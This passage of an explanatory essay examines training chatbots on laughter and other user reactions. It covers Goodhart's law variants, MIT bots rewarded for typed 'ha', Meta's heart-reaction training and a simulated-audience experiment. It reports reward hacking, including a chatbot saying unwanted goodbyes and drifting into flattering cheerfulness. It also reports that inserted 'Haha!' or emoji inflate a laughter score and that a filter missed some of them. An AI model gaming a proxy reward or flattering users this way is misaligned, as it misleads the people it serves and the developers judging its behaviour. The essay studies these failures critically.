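The result depends on the coefficients. If they were swapped, the selected replies would average 1.6 in F and 0.8 in S. The funniness coefficient of 0.3 may be too low for people listening to jokes in a laboratory. With sociality held constant, the model implies a correlation of 0.375 between funniness and laughter, well below the 0.56–0.73 that Reisenzein and colleagues report. But those studies compared people's expressions with their own amusement, and a joke's general funniness probably predicts one person's laughter less well.

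Training goes further than selection, because it changes which replies the chatbot produces. Suppose the reward is 0.3F + 0.6S, and training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, with price β. In this model, training raises the averages by

F: 0.3 × v_F / β

S: 0.6 × v_S / β

where v_F and v_S are the variances of F and S among the replies the chatbot gave before training. If both variances are 1, sociality rises twice as much as funniness. If the replies originally varied only half as much in funniness as in sociality, v_F is 0.25 and sociality rises eight times as much. This gives "easy" a definite meaning. A change is easy if the chatbot already produces plenty of replies in that direction, so a chatbot that is often warm but seldom funny would mostly become warmer.

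The model also shows that the third premise is wrong as stated. Training favours the easier cause of laughter, but the other cause still has some influence. Easy tricks may also become less effective with repetition. Provine's students laughed less each time he replayed the laugh box, and if people tire of a chatbot's chuckles in the same way, jokes will become a relatively better source of reward.

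The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong. If funniness and sociality are independent, training on laughter produces some humour and more social pleasing. To conclude that it produces no humour, one would have to show that the two conflict, as they might if the funniest replies tend to be dry or biting. In the model, the gain in funniness from selecting on laughter is proportional to 0.3 + 0.6r, where r is the correlation between funniness and sociality. The gain disappears when r is −0.5, and if r is lower still, the replies that get the most laughter are less funny than average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) makes the general point that how a goal relates to a proxy's error can matter a great deal when someone optimises the proxy. The sign of r is hard to guess for a chatbot, because friendly teasing can be both funny and warm, but constant reassurance leaves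 little room for jokes.

### Goodhart's law and a noisy measure

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that regularities in data tend to collapse once someone uses them "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from its goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

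In the **regressional** case, choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect proxy also favors errors that happen to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. In the laughter model, the top 1% of replies averaged 2.67 in L, of which 1.47 was noise. If the developer showed the same replies to new users, their laughter would average only 1.2.

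*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to deal with, because a designer can correct for it with Bayes' rule. Someone who knows the coefficients can predict that a reply with a laughter score of 2.67 will have a funniness of about 0.8, and so avoid overestimating it. The correction gives an unbiased forecast but doesn't show which of two replies with the same laughter score is funnier.

A blog post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to be about regressional effects. The objection is reasonable, because no regularity collapses in the model. Laughter was a noisy measure from the start, and its correlation of 0.3 with funniness holds for the whole set of replies both before and after the developer picks the best ones. In the other three variants, optimisation either takes the system somewhere the old relationship no longer holds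 or changes the relationship itself.

**Extremal** error can occur when a relationship learned in ordinary conditions fails in extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In ordinary chats, more laughter may well go with better jokes. But in a conversation with a laugh every few seconds, someone may be giddy or nervous and laughing at almost anything. A reward model trained on ordinary chats would have few examples of this. According to *Embedded Agency*, the problem may not appear under weak optimisation, which makes it harder to anticipate than regressional error.

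**Causal.** A feature can predict a good result without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Training then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, friends may use nicknames and also laugh a lot because they know which jokes suit each other. A reward model trained on their chats could learn that nicknames predict laughter, but using nicknames with strangers wouldn't teach a chatbot what they find funny.

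Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where someone changes the measurement directly, such as a teacher who alters grades. Adding "Haha!" to a reply to raise a simulated audience's score is similar, since the joke stays the same.

An **adversarial** failure happens when someone with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. If a studio paid comedy writers by the laugh, the writers could fill the theatre with friends. Campbell's law is a similar claim that the more officials rely on a social indicator in public policy, the more people will corrupt it.

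Like the cobra breeders, a chatbot trained on laughter may increase its reward in a way its trainers overlooked, such as by flattering people to get laughs. This can happen even if the chatbot doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Gao and colleagues thought their models were not powerful enough to actively manipulate the proxy, but they warned that their results might not hold for more capable systems. Today's systems are far more capable than those of 2022.

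Whether an error counts as noise or as one of the other failures also depends on whether the developer selects replies or trains the chatbot. If the developer only picks from existing replies and ignores sociality, then in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme sociality is an extra cause of laughter that makes regressional error worse. Once a chatbot learns to increase sociality, deliberately or as an effect of training, laughs that used to be some evidence of a good joke may become evidence of little except that habit.

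The size of the rarest errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a model in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If extreme errors are much more common than that, and more common than extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the highest scores. In that case, picking the highest scores gives worse results than picking moderately high ones.

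Most laughs last about a second, but occasionally two people set each other off and can't stop, as the BBC cricket commentators did. If a developer uses the number of seconds of laughter as the reward, a few such fits could dominate the highest scores, even though their length may depend more on contagion than on the joke. A reward of 1 for any laugh and 0 for none prevents this, but it gives a brilliant joke no more credit than a passable one.

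Only a separate measure of funniness can show which problem a developer has. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes plotting the true reward against the amount of optimisation, then subtracting the highest true reward from the final one. Suppose people who read the replies alone rate their funniness at 0.50 before training, 0.62 halfway through and 0.48 at the end. The result is −0.14, and the developer should have stopped earlier. If the ratings had risen slowly and levelled off at 0.62, the result would be zero, and laughter would have been a weak guide but not a harmful one. The laugh count could rise throughout training in both cases.

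## Systems trained on people's laughter, faces and emoji

In 2019 and 2020, Natasha Jaques and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rewarded chatbots for making people type "ha", then checked the results against other people's ratings.

### Chatbots rewarded for "ha" and "lol"

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained more than 40 chatbots on film dialogue and casual Reddit conversations, and put them on a website for people to talk to. These models were tiny by today's standards. The ones they later trained with rewards had fewer than 100 million parameters, and models that small often lost track of the conversation after a few sentences.

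The researchers saved the conversations and scored each reply by what the person typed next. One score counted the "ha"s in the message, and the 2020 version also counted strings such as "lol". "Hahaha" would presumably score higher than "ha", although the person isn't necessarily three times as amused. The 2020 team tried about 30 possible rewards and kept those that were higher for replies users had voted up than for replies they had voted down. Conversation length failed this test. Laughter passed, so people seem to have typed "ha" more often after replies they liked.

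The chatbots learned only from saved conversations and couldn't try out new replies during training, which is called offline reinforcement learning. The team chose this approach for safety, because users can teach a bot to be abusive if it learns from live conversations. They cited a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious within 24 hours of its release in 2016.

In offline learning, the training program estimates how much reward each possible next word will lead to, then favours the words with the highest estimates. The estimates are mostly guesswork for word sequences that hardly ever occur in the saved conversations, and a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows a great many such sequences. Choosing the highest estimates therefore tends to select ones that are too high. A bot learning live would say the overrated sentence, get no laugh and lower its estimate, but a bot learning offline gets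 no new feedback to correct the error.

Jaques and her colleagues used two remedies. They estimated future reward several times, each time with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and used only the lowest estimate. They also applied the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, at a strength equivalent to β = 2 in the 2020 experiment.

Without the penalty, a bot trained on several rewards, including one for asking questions, asked a question every turn and made each message as long as the software allowed. It produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Bots trained with the penalty wrote recognisable English and wished people a great day.

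In a 2020 paper, Jaques and colleagues reported that bots trained on laughter became "extremely supportive and cheerful" compared with the others. They measured this by counting phrases such as "you're not alone" and words such as "happy" and "great". They chose these words and phrases after noticing the change, so the counts confirm their impression without testing a prediction. Bots trained on other signs of a good reaction also became more cheerful, though apparently less so.

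The simple model of training on laughter predicts this result, since in that model a chatbot that is often warm and seldom funny mostly becomes warmer. But this is an easy test for the model to pass, because a network this small could readily produce "I hope you have a great day" and could hardly write a joke. A chatbot that can write good jokes might respond differently to a reward for laughter.

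### What people thought of the laughter bots

For the 2020 experiment, Jaques and colleagues trained the bots on 45,179 pairs of messages and replies, after removing profanities and one-character messages. They recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person exchanged at least six messages with a bot before rating its quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7 each, for a total between 5 and 35.

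The 2019 experiment was smaller, with 14,232 pairs, but had 90 raters. Its bots started from a richer model that had extra training in following the mood and meaning of a conversation. The 2020 paper repeats those ratings and adds one for the richer model before any reward training. The average totals were:

| Reward | Simpler model (2020) | Richer model (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.03 | 18.59 |
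| Positive sentiment in the user's message | 14.40 | 15.40 |
| Users' votes | 14.53 | 13.00 |
| Users' typed laughter | 14.28 | 12.98 |

The original model scored higher both times. With the simpler model, the laughter bot's total was 1.75 points lower, but each total has a margin of error of about two points, so the real difference could be zero. More than half of the gap was in the diversity score, because the laughter bot repeated itself more. Its average for empathy was 3.08, the same as the original model's, so raters didn't score it higher for all the support it offered.

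With the richer model, the gap was 5.6 points, too large to attribute to chance. The laughter bot also did worse than the one trained on sentiment. One likely reason is that every message has some sentiment, but few contain a laugh. The 2019 paper calls laughter "an extremely rare event", and a program with few successes has little to learn from. Votes were even rarer, and the bots trained on them scored almost the same as the laughter bots in both experiments.

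The two experiments tested 16 bots that each learned from a single reward. None scored higher than its original model, and even the best, which learned to avoid repetition, scored slightly lower. The results therefore do not show that laughter is an especially bad reward. Much of the loss probably came from the training method and the small amount of data. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the bots kept returning to a narrow range of replies that had happened to earn rewards.

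The bots that the 2020 team trained on eight rewards at once, including laughter, provide better evidence of a conflict between reactions and ratings. People typed more laughs and more positive messages to both versions of these bots than to the original model, yet rated them much lower (12.2 and 11.3, compared with 16.0). We can't say how much of this was due to the laughter reward, which made up only a tenth of the total. Jaques and colleagues had already concluded in 2019 that their rewards were "not a perfect proxy" for people's judgements of quality.

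Raters were not asked in either experiment whether a bot was funny, so the ratings don't show whether the bots became more or less funny.

### Reading approval from a face

Faces give a training program far more feedback than the occasional "ha", provided it can interpret them. Two 2020 studies tested this on tasks unrelated to humour.

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues used TAMER, a method in which a person trains a program by pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. Earlier TAMER studies had found that people press the keys often at first but rarely later. A program that could also learn from their faces might keep learning after they stopped pressing.

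The researchers set up computers in the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam and asked visitors to spend 15 minutes teaching a character to play a version of *Super Mario Bros.* They analysed data from 498 of the 561 participants, who were aged 6 to 72. One group worked under ordinary conditions. A second was told, falsely, that the program would also learn from their facial expressions, when it used only their key presses. A third could see a leaderboard of how their friends and relatives in the same room were doing, and a fourth got both the false information and the leaderboard.

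Li's team then trained a neural network to predict which key a person had pressed from two seconds of video around each key press. Its accuracy was 66% under ordinary conditions, 70% when people thought their expressions counted, 73% with a leaderboard and 78% with both. Random guessing gave about 50%. For approving key presses alone, accuracy ranged from 62% to 79%.

To test whether the network's guesses were accurate enough to train the character, Li and colleagues replayed the recorded training sessions with those guesses in place of the key presses. In the first three groups, the character learned only slightly better than it did from random feedback. In the fourth, where the network's accuracy on approval reached 79%, the character scored about 10 points. It would have scored about 20 with perfect guesses, and finishing a level was worth 100.

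Even perfect guesses limited how well the character could learn, because they recorded only whether visitors approved or disapproved, not how strongly. The character did well early on, when visitors taught it to run to the right. Its score fell when many of them tried to teach it harder things, such as picking up mushrooms. It recovered with the original feedback, which carried different weights, but not with simple approval and disapproval. A reward of 1 for any laugh and 0 for none also leaves out how strong the reaction was.

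The conditions that made faces easier to read also made them less natural. People exaggerated their expressions when they thought the program was watching, and competition made almost the whole face more active. Faces were hardest to read in the ordinary condition, which is closest to someone glancing at a chatbot. The network also received key presses that indicated when people were reacting to the game, which a real product would not have. As Li's team point out, someone may smile "for any number of reasons that have nothing to do with the agent".

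In the EMPATHIC study, Cui and colleagues had seventeen people watch a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers didn't ask them to teach anything. The participants knew their pay depended on the taxi's score, but not that the researchers wanted to train a program on their faces.

Because of the payment, the researchers knew that a passenger was good for the viewer and a crash was bad. They could therefore work out what each person's expressions meant by training a network to connect those expressions with these events.

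The task was hard even for people. The six researchers watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the three events from the viewers' faces. Five did better than chance on average, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin. The trained network also beat chance. In a small live test with ten new viewers, the taxi used their faces to update its estimates of which objects were good, and with nine of them it earned more than a taxi that moved at random.

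The network also worked on a different task, in which a robot sorted cans for recycling. It ranked eight attempts using the pooled reactions of 14 people, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct one, on a scale from −1 to 1. These people had also watched the taxi, so the result doesn't show that the network could handle a new task and new faces together.

Humour has no equivalent of the taxi's score, so designers who want to teach a network which expressions mean that a joke is good would first need jokes whose funniness they had measured in some other way. The viewers also sat in an isolated room with nothing else to look at. Cui and colleagues note that people usually have their own tasks to do, and that people who know a machine is learning from their faces may pull faces on purpose.

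### Robots that watch their audience

Some robots have learned directly from whether people seem to be enjoying themselves. Li and colleagues describe a chess-playing companion that Leite and colleagues built for children. It tried different ways of showing empathy, and its reward was the change in how positive the child seemed before and after each attempt. Using the change partly corrects for some children smiling more than others. Li and colleagues also review a study in which Gordon and colleagues put a robot tutor in preschool classrooms for two months. The robot combined signs of engagement and pleasure on each child's face into a reward, and learned to motivate each of the 34 children differently.

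A robot comedian faces a simpler version of the problem, because its audience has come to laugh. Heather Knight staged some of the first such performances with Nao, the robot from the tongue-twister experiment. According to *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025), a review of live comedy with AI, the robot told jokes written by people. Cameras tracked the audience's mood after each line, and the robot used this feedback to choose its next joke.

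Knight's robot could only choose from jokes it had been given, so it had little room to exploit the signal. At worst, it would pick jokes that suited a particular crowd's mood instead of the best ones. Later robots had more freedom. Li and colleagues report that Ritschel and André, and Weber and colleagues, used people's audible laughs and visible smiles to shape a robot's humour. The designers decided in advance how much each reaction should count, instead of learning it from data as in the taxi experiment, so the reward depended directly on their assumptions about the value of a smile.

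Laughter at a robot on stage may also have little to do with its material. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* suggests that audiences may have responded to the novelty of the shows as well as the quality of the comedy. In improvised performances with a robot controlled by a language model, the comedy came from a human actor trying to justify whatever the robot had said. Using those laughs to reward the robot's lines would have rewarded the model for the actor's skill, and the model might have learned to favor nonsense.

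### Hearts at Meta

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is the closest recent successor to the MIT chatbots. Han and colleagues call the method Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback. Meta's chatbot had 70 billion parameters, roughly 900 times as many as the simpler MIT model, and the company tested the results on its own users.

They chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to come back. When the share of a new user's first-day messages that got a heart was ten percentage points higher, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-ups, the odds were 5% higher. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it doesn't show that the hearts, or whatever earned them, brought people back. People also return to things out of habit or loneliness, so returning doesn't necessarily mean they were satisfied.

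The team then built a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages did, so they assembled a million examples in which 10% had hearts. They labelled every reply without a heart a failure, even if the user had liked it. The model scored a random reply with a heart higher than a random reply without one 85% of the time.

The reward model was also good at comparing whole chatbots. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. However, the developers hadn't trained any of those versions to get hearts, so the correlation didn't show that the scores would stay reliable once training began to push them up.

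The reward model had clear blind spots. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down a chatbot for rightly refusing a request, because users seldom send a heart to a refusal. Han's team therefore combined it with two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and trained three chatbots that differed only in how much hearts counted:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
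|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Meta assigned users to the three chatbots at random, and each chatbot answered at least a million messages. The gains in hearts were therefore caused by the training, not by differences between the users. The gains were small in absolute terms: about 1,000 of every million messages received a heart with the baseline, compared with 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one.

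The moderate version's gain is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 19% and is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent. Someone who sends hearts all day is therefore counted as many separate people. The evidence for a gain is much stronger for the aggressive version, whose interval is 19–37%.

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. The helpfulness model was trained on pairs of answers, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to the other. If the average scores can be read this way, a difference of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. That loss is noticeable but smaller than 16% sounds. It is also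 a reward model's estimate, and nobody asked the users whether the chatbot had become less helpful.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

Replies changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. The aggressive version also developed an odd tendency to end conversations. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye and offered its best wishes, then did the same after the messages that followed.

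The habit came from the data, in which users often sent a heart as a friendly way to end a chat. Messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model learned this association, and training then produced more goodbyes, including some to people who didn't want to leave. This illustrates the causal form of Goodhart's law, since a satisfying conversation may end in both a goodbye and a heart, but saying goodbye early doesn't make the conversation satisfying.

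The goodbyes can't explain much of the rise in hearts, however. They increased from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies. If every extra "bye" had been twice as likely as an average message to earn a heart, the total number of hearts would have risen by only about 2%, but the aggressive version gained 28%. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the change in tone.

Training on hearts changed the chatbot's questions more than its goodbyes. Both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. In one example, a user said they were unhappy, and the baseline offered to listen and asked "What's on your mind?" The version trained on hearts also offered to talk, but it left out that question and added that tough times are temporary and that help was available. The reward model scored the second reply higher. That reply may deserve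 a heart more, but the first makes it easier for the person to keep talking.

Han's team found visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but the moderate version also said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and asked half as many questions. The researchers could see this change only by counting, because no single reply looks strange and someone reading a few conversations might not notice anything wrong.

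Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where they had also been most common in the training data. A user who asks for a tax deadline is unlikely to send a heart however good the answer is, so training could increase hearts more by changing how the chatbot talked to people who wanted company or comfort. Pleasing replies may be most likely to differ from good ones for these users. Research on sycophancy examines this problem directly.

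The reward model predicted users' reactions fairly well. Its scores rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, fairly close to the actual increases in hearts. The main problem was that the chatbot received more hearts but scored worse on helpfulness, which a more accurate reward model wouldn't have fixed. Han's team suggest counting hearts only when a reply is already helpful enough, instead of adding up weighted scores.

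### From hearts to laughs

Meta's experiment with hearts can't show how much more often a chatbot trained on laughter would make people laugh, or whether its jokes would improve. People send hearts for comfort, encouragement and correct answers, none of which need be amusing. Sending a heart is always deliberate, while a laugh can be spontaneous. Laughter can also spread round a room as other people hear it, which a heart can't do.

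A chatbot trained on laughter probably wouldn't pick up the habit of saying goodbye either. People tend to send hearts at the end of a conversation, but they often laugh in the middle of one, which invites the other person to go on. It might learn to keep people talking, perhaps by teasing them or returning to a joke that worked earlier.

The process that produced this habit should also apply to typed laughter. A reward model learns which situations people react in, as well as which replies are good, and training then steers conversations towards those situations. Training on hearts steered them towards fond farewells, and training on typed laughter could steer them towards greetings, awkward moments or the user's own jokes, since people laugh at all of these.

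The shift towards warmth also seems likely to carry over, because it happened in both experiments. Training on typed laughter made the small MIT bots supportive and cheerful, and training on hearts made Meta's much more capable chatbot bubbly. The MIT result could have been a side effect of using models too weak to joke, but that doesn't explain the result with Meta's model. Still, training on hearts does little to reward humor. An experiment that trained a modern chatbot on real users' laughs, and had other people judge its jokes, would provide much better evidence than either of these.

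### Hume AI and "proxies of human happiness"

Hume AI set out to train on a much wider range of reactions. Alan Cowen, then its chief executive, made his remark about "proxies of human happiness" in March 2024, when the company raised $50 million and introduced a talking chatbot called the Empathic Voice Interface (EVI). Hume AI's *Hume Raises $50M Series B and Releases New Empathic Voice Interface* describes EVI as a system that "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction".

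The announcement gives few details about how this worked. It mentions training data from "millions of human interactions" and describes an earlier product that used measurements of people's expressions to predict their preferences. It doesn't specify which reactions counted as happiness, how heavily the system weighted laughter or how often it updated itself. It also doesn't compare EVI with a version that hadn't learned from reactions, as the MIT and Meta researchers did with their chatbots. CDO Magazine reported at the time that the system made mistakes even in casual conversations about what someone wanted for lunch.

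Hume called its method "reinforcement learning from human expression". Contrary Research's *Hume AI*, a profile written for investors, describes it as refining the system's output towards the preferred qualities of a human voice. That sounds more like teaching a machine to speak well than to make listeners happy. The two goals can overlap, but a pleasant voice is a much narrower target than human happiness, and EVI's fluent speech is no evidence that Hume achieved the wider aim.

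Hume AI has since changed direction. In January 2026, Cowen and several engineers left for Google DeepMind as part of a licensing agreement, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026). HIT Consultant's *Hume AI Taps Appen Veteran Andrew Ettinger as CEO* (2026) reports that his successor, Andrew Ettinger, came from the data company Appen and took over while Hume was expanding its research infrastructure business.

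Hume AI now says it is "building the data and evaluation layer for emotionally intelligent voice AI". It sells recordings, tests and feedback to other developers, and ranks their voice models. One of its services uses trained raters to assess what it is like to talk to a system, although Cowen dismissed human ratings in 2024.

Hume AI's *Emotional intelligence is a training time property not a prompt* offers developers both an evaluation of their voice models and a reward signal for training them, and says that the two share "the same labeled corpus". Sharing a corpus weakens the evaluation as a check on the training. If the people who labelled the recordings mistook polite laughs for delighted ones, the reward would encourage a voice model to elicit polite laughs, and the evaluation could then count those laughs as evidence that users were delighted.

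## Systems trained on predicted laughter

Training on real laughs requires people to react to a large number of replies. One analysis in *Comedic Fool's Gold* covers 12,800 training conversations, or about 128,000 replies at ten per conversation, and nobody could react naturally to all of them. A model that predicts laughter can score every reply, and its scores can differ between two replies even when neither would make anyone laugh.

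Developers can train a laughter predictor on recordings of audiences. Or they can prompt a general language model, whose training data presumably includes many chats containing "haha", to predict how a listener would respond.

### Learning from recorded audiences

Talks and comedy shows are convenient training material because the audience has already marked the funny parts by laughing. Chen and Lee (2017), in *Predicting Audience's Laughter Using Convolutional Neural Network*, used 1,192 transcripts of TED talks, most of which note where the audience laughed. They paired each of 4,726 sentences that drew a laugh with a nearby sentence that didn't. Using nearby sentences makes it harder for a model to succeed just by learning which topics get more laughs. But laughter is rarer in actual talks than in this evenly split set, so a model trained on the set would predict laughter too often unless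 someone corrected for the difference.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) chose audience laughter for *SMILE* because they considered it clearer and less subjective than one person's laugh. Their 887 clips come from sitcoms (484) and TED talks (403). They required each laugh to begin within a second of the last words, to exclude laughs at anything other than the punchline. This rule, like Provine's similar one for overheard laughter, leaves out many of the laughs in ordinary conversation, so the clips represent laughter that comes right after a punchline.

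Each clip comes with a written explanation of the laugh, usually drafted by a language model and then chosen and corrected by people. A version of GPT-3 trained on these explanations could explain new laughs, although evaluators preferred the human-approved explanation 66% of the time. Every clip contains a laugh, so a model trained only on this collection can't learn when people don't laugh.

Stand-up recordings offer far more material. For *StandUp4AI* (2025), Barriere, Gomez and colleagues gathered 334 hours of video in seven languages and used software to mark whether a laugh followed each word. The software made many mistakes, scoring 0.58 out of 1 on 70 hand-marked videos, on a measure that penalises both missed laughs and false alarms. A model that predicted laughs from the words alone scored about 0.42. The researchers ignored how loud each laugh was because recording levels varied,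 so quiet and loud laughs count the same.

A predictor can also learn things about a performance that have little to do with the jokes. *Timing In stand-up Comedy* (Zribi, Cafiero and colleagues, 2026) analysed 90 filmed stand-up specials. Personal and bodily subjects drew more laughter than geopolitics, and topics that comedians delivered with more movement drew much less, perhaps because comedians stand still before a punchline. Topics with more close-ups drew slightly more laughter. This could be chance, since there were only 24 topics, but editors may also cut to a close-up because the audience is laughing. A predictor given the video could then detect the laugh from the editing rather than from the joke.

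### When the laughter was added or amplified

Alnajjar, Hämäläinen and colleagues used all 236 episodes of the sitcom *Friends* in *When to Laugh and How Hard?* (2022). Software found 7,422 usable laughs. The researchers labelled the ten seconds before each laugh humorous and treated the length of the laugh as a measure of how funny the joke was. Their model correctly classified clips as humorous or not 78% of the time, while always answering "not humorous" would have been correct about 56% of the time. Its predictions of laugh length were off by 0.6 seconds on average.

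Alnajjar and colleagues call this laughter prerecorded, but they also write that much of it came from a live studio audience. Live laughter shows how people reacted, even if they partly caught it from each other, while added laughter shows where a programme maker thought a laugh belonged. Labels based on added laughter are useful for finding jokes, since programme makers know where the jokes are, but much less useful for telling good jokes from bad ones, because programme makers can also add laughter to a joke that fell flat.

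If an editor amplifies a titter into a roar, the label still marks when people laughed but overstates how much. The length of a laugh is also unreliable, because an editor can trim a long one or extend a short one. Alnajjar and colleagues assume that "a lack of laughter indicates no humor", but a live audience can miss a good joke, and an editor may leave out a laugh that would cover the next line.

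Added laughter can still teach a model something about humour. In *FunnyNet-W*, Liu, Courant and Kalogeiton (2024) trained a model to recognise moments that come before laughter in sitcoms and talks, using audio that excluded the laughter itself. The model could also identify hand-labelled funny moments in a sitcom without canned laughter. This is good evidence that it had learned more than where technicians put laughs, but the test was still on a sitcom.

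Applying a laughter predictor to ordinary conversation is a bigger change. Shoda (2022), in *Laughter Computing in TED Talks*, questioned whether humour in TED talks resembles humour elsewhere, and compared it with jokes that people had submitted to a website. A chatbot rewarded by a predictor trained on sitcoms might learn to talk like a sitcom character, which would be tiresome for a user who wants help with a spreadsheet.

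### A simulated audience for office chat

Sam Larson's *Comedic Fool's Gold* used a general language model as the audience instead of training one on recordings. Two other models chat about office tasks, such as sorting a supply closet or debugging a spreadsheet. One of them is the model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B (about 30 billion parameters). It has instructions to reply naturally in one or two sentences, but none to be funny. On some turns, its partner gives it chances to be funny by teasing it, joking, complaining, swearing or pointing out something odd.

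After each reply, the audience model, GLM-4.5-Air, reads the conversation and continues it as another participant. Larson's program doesn't need the audience to write a laugh. It reads off the probability that the audience's next response would begin with one. If L is the natural logarithm of that probability, the reply's humour score, which Larson calls "taste", is

max(L + 18.4, 0) / 18.4

A probability of about one in 100 million or less scores 0, and certainty scores 1. Because the score is logarithmic, differences between very small probabilities still affect it. In an evaluation of the first training run, L averaged about −14.3, which corresponds to less than one chance in a million. The training program therefore mostly compared replies that the audience was almost certain not to laugh at.

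The humour score was only part of the reward. The reward also rose when replies stayed on topic and didn't repeat earlier ones, and fell when they contained stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters or text between asterisks. In the last two of three training runs, humour had a weight of 0.6, and staying on topic and avoiding repetition had 0.2 each. The program averaged the reward over each of eight versions of a conversation and shifted the model towards the versions that scored higher.

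### Raising the score without a better joke

Larson tested whether small changes to a conversation could raise predicted laughter. Adding "Haha!" to a reply raised L by an average of 6.36 nats across 500 conversations. Each nat multiplies the predicted probability by e, or about 2.72, so this increase makes laughter about 580 times as likely. A laughing emoji added 5.75 nats, while "Nice!" added only 1.19 and "Okay." made almost no difference. The increases therefore came mainly from signs of laughter and not just from extra words.

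A 580-fold increase from the average in the first run's evaluation would raise the probability of laughter to only about one in 2,700. But only a very good joke would make as much difference as "Haha!"

Larson's first remedy was to delete laughter from the copy of the trained model's replies that the audience scored, leaving the replies themselves unchanged. But the partner's laughter could also raise the score. When the partner had laughed earlier, leaving that laughter in the audience's copy raised the humour score of the trained model's next reply by 0.102, which makes predicted laughter six or seven times as likely. When the partner had not laughed earlier, the same change in processing made almost no difference.

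This resembles contagion between people, and a realistic audience probably should laugh more readily after someone else has laughed. That realism is a drawback here because the reward is supposed to measure what the latest reply contributed, so Larson deleted laughter from both speakers' messages. Deleting it also discards some useful evidence, since the partner may have laughed because the trained model had just said something funny.

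After the filter deleted laughter from both sides, adding "Haha!", "lol", "lmfao" or several similar expressions changed L by at most 0.06 nats. But the filter didn't recognise three emoji or the emoticon "xD", which still added 4.4 to 5.6 nats. It caught "(laughs)" only partly, leaving a gain of about 2 nats. A list of forbidden expressions is hard to complete because people keep inventing ways to type a laugh.

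Larson devised the tricks in these tests; the trained model did not discover them. Larson checked about 150,000 of the model's replies for the four unfiltered expressions. The most common appeared at most 15 times per 16,000 replies, far too rarely to explain the training results. The tests show what a model could exploit with more training or a different starting point.

Larson also tried to reward surprise directly. A program predicted an ordinary reply and one with a twist, then accepted the actual reply if it was far enough from the ordinary one and closer to the one with a twist. It accepted 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies whose words had been shuffled into nonsense. An added fluency test filtered out the nonsense but also some of the witty replies, so Larson dropped the idea.

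### What the training changed

To compare the final model with the original, Larson used a different formula from the one used in training:

C = F × (1 − S) × (1 + 0.5T) × B

F is the share of replies that stay on topic, S measures repetition, and T is the average humour score. B is 1 if no reply contains an asterisk or any of the forbidden characters, and 0 otherwise, so a single stray character can reduce a whole conversation's score to zero.

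Across 1,000 pairs of conversations, the combined score rose by 0.0903, from 0.6516 to 0.7419. The humour score rose by only 0.0092. Before the run, Larson had set a target of at least 0.015.

Humour contributed very little to the combined gain. In the formula, an increase of 0.0092 in T raises C by about 0.003, roughly a thirtieth of the total gain. Most of the improvement came from a fall in the number of conversations that scored zero, from 184 to 110. This drop alone would raise C by about 0.059 if the average score of the other conversations stayed at its original level. Those conversations also scored somewhat higher. The model had mainly become tidier and better at staying on the subject.

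The humour gain is also small by another measure, at about 0.17 nats, which makes laughter roughly 18% more likely. Adding "Hmm." to a reply had about the same effect in the earlier probes, before Larson changed the filter.

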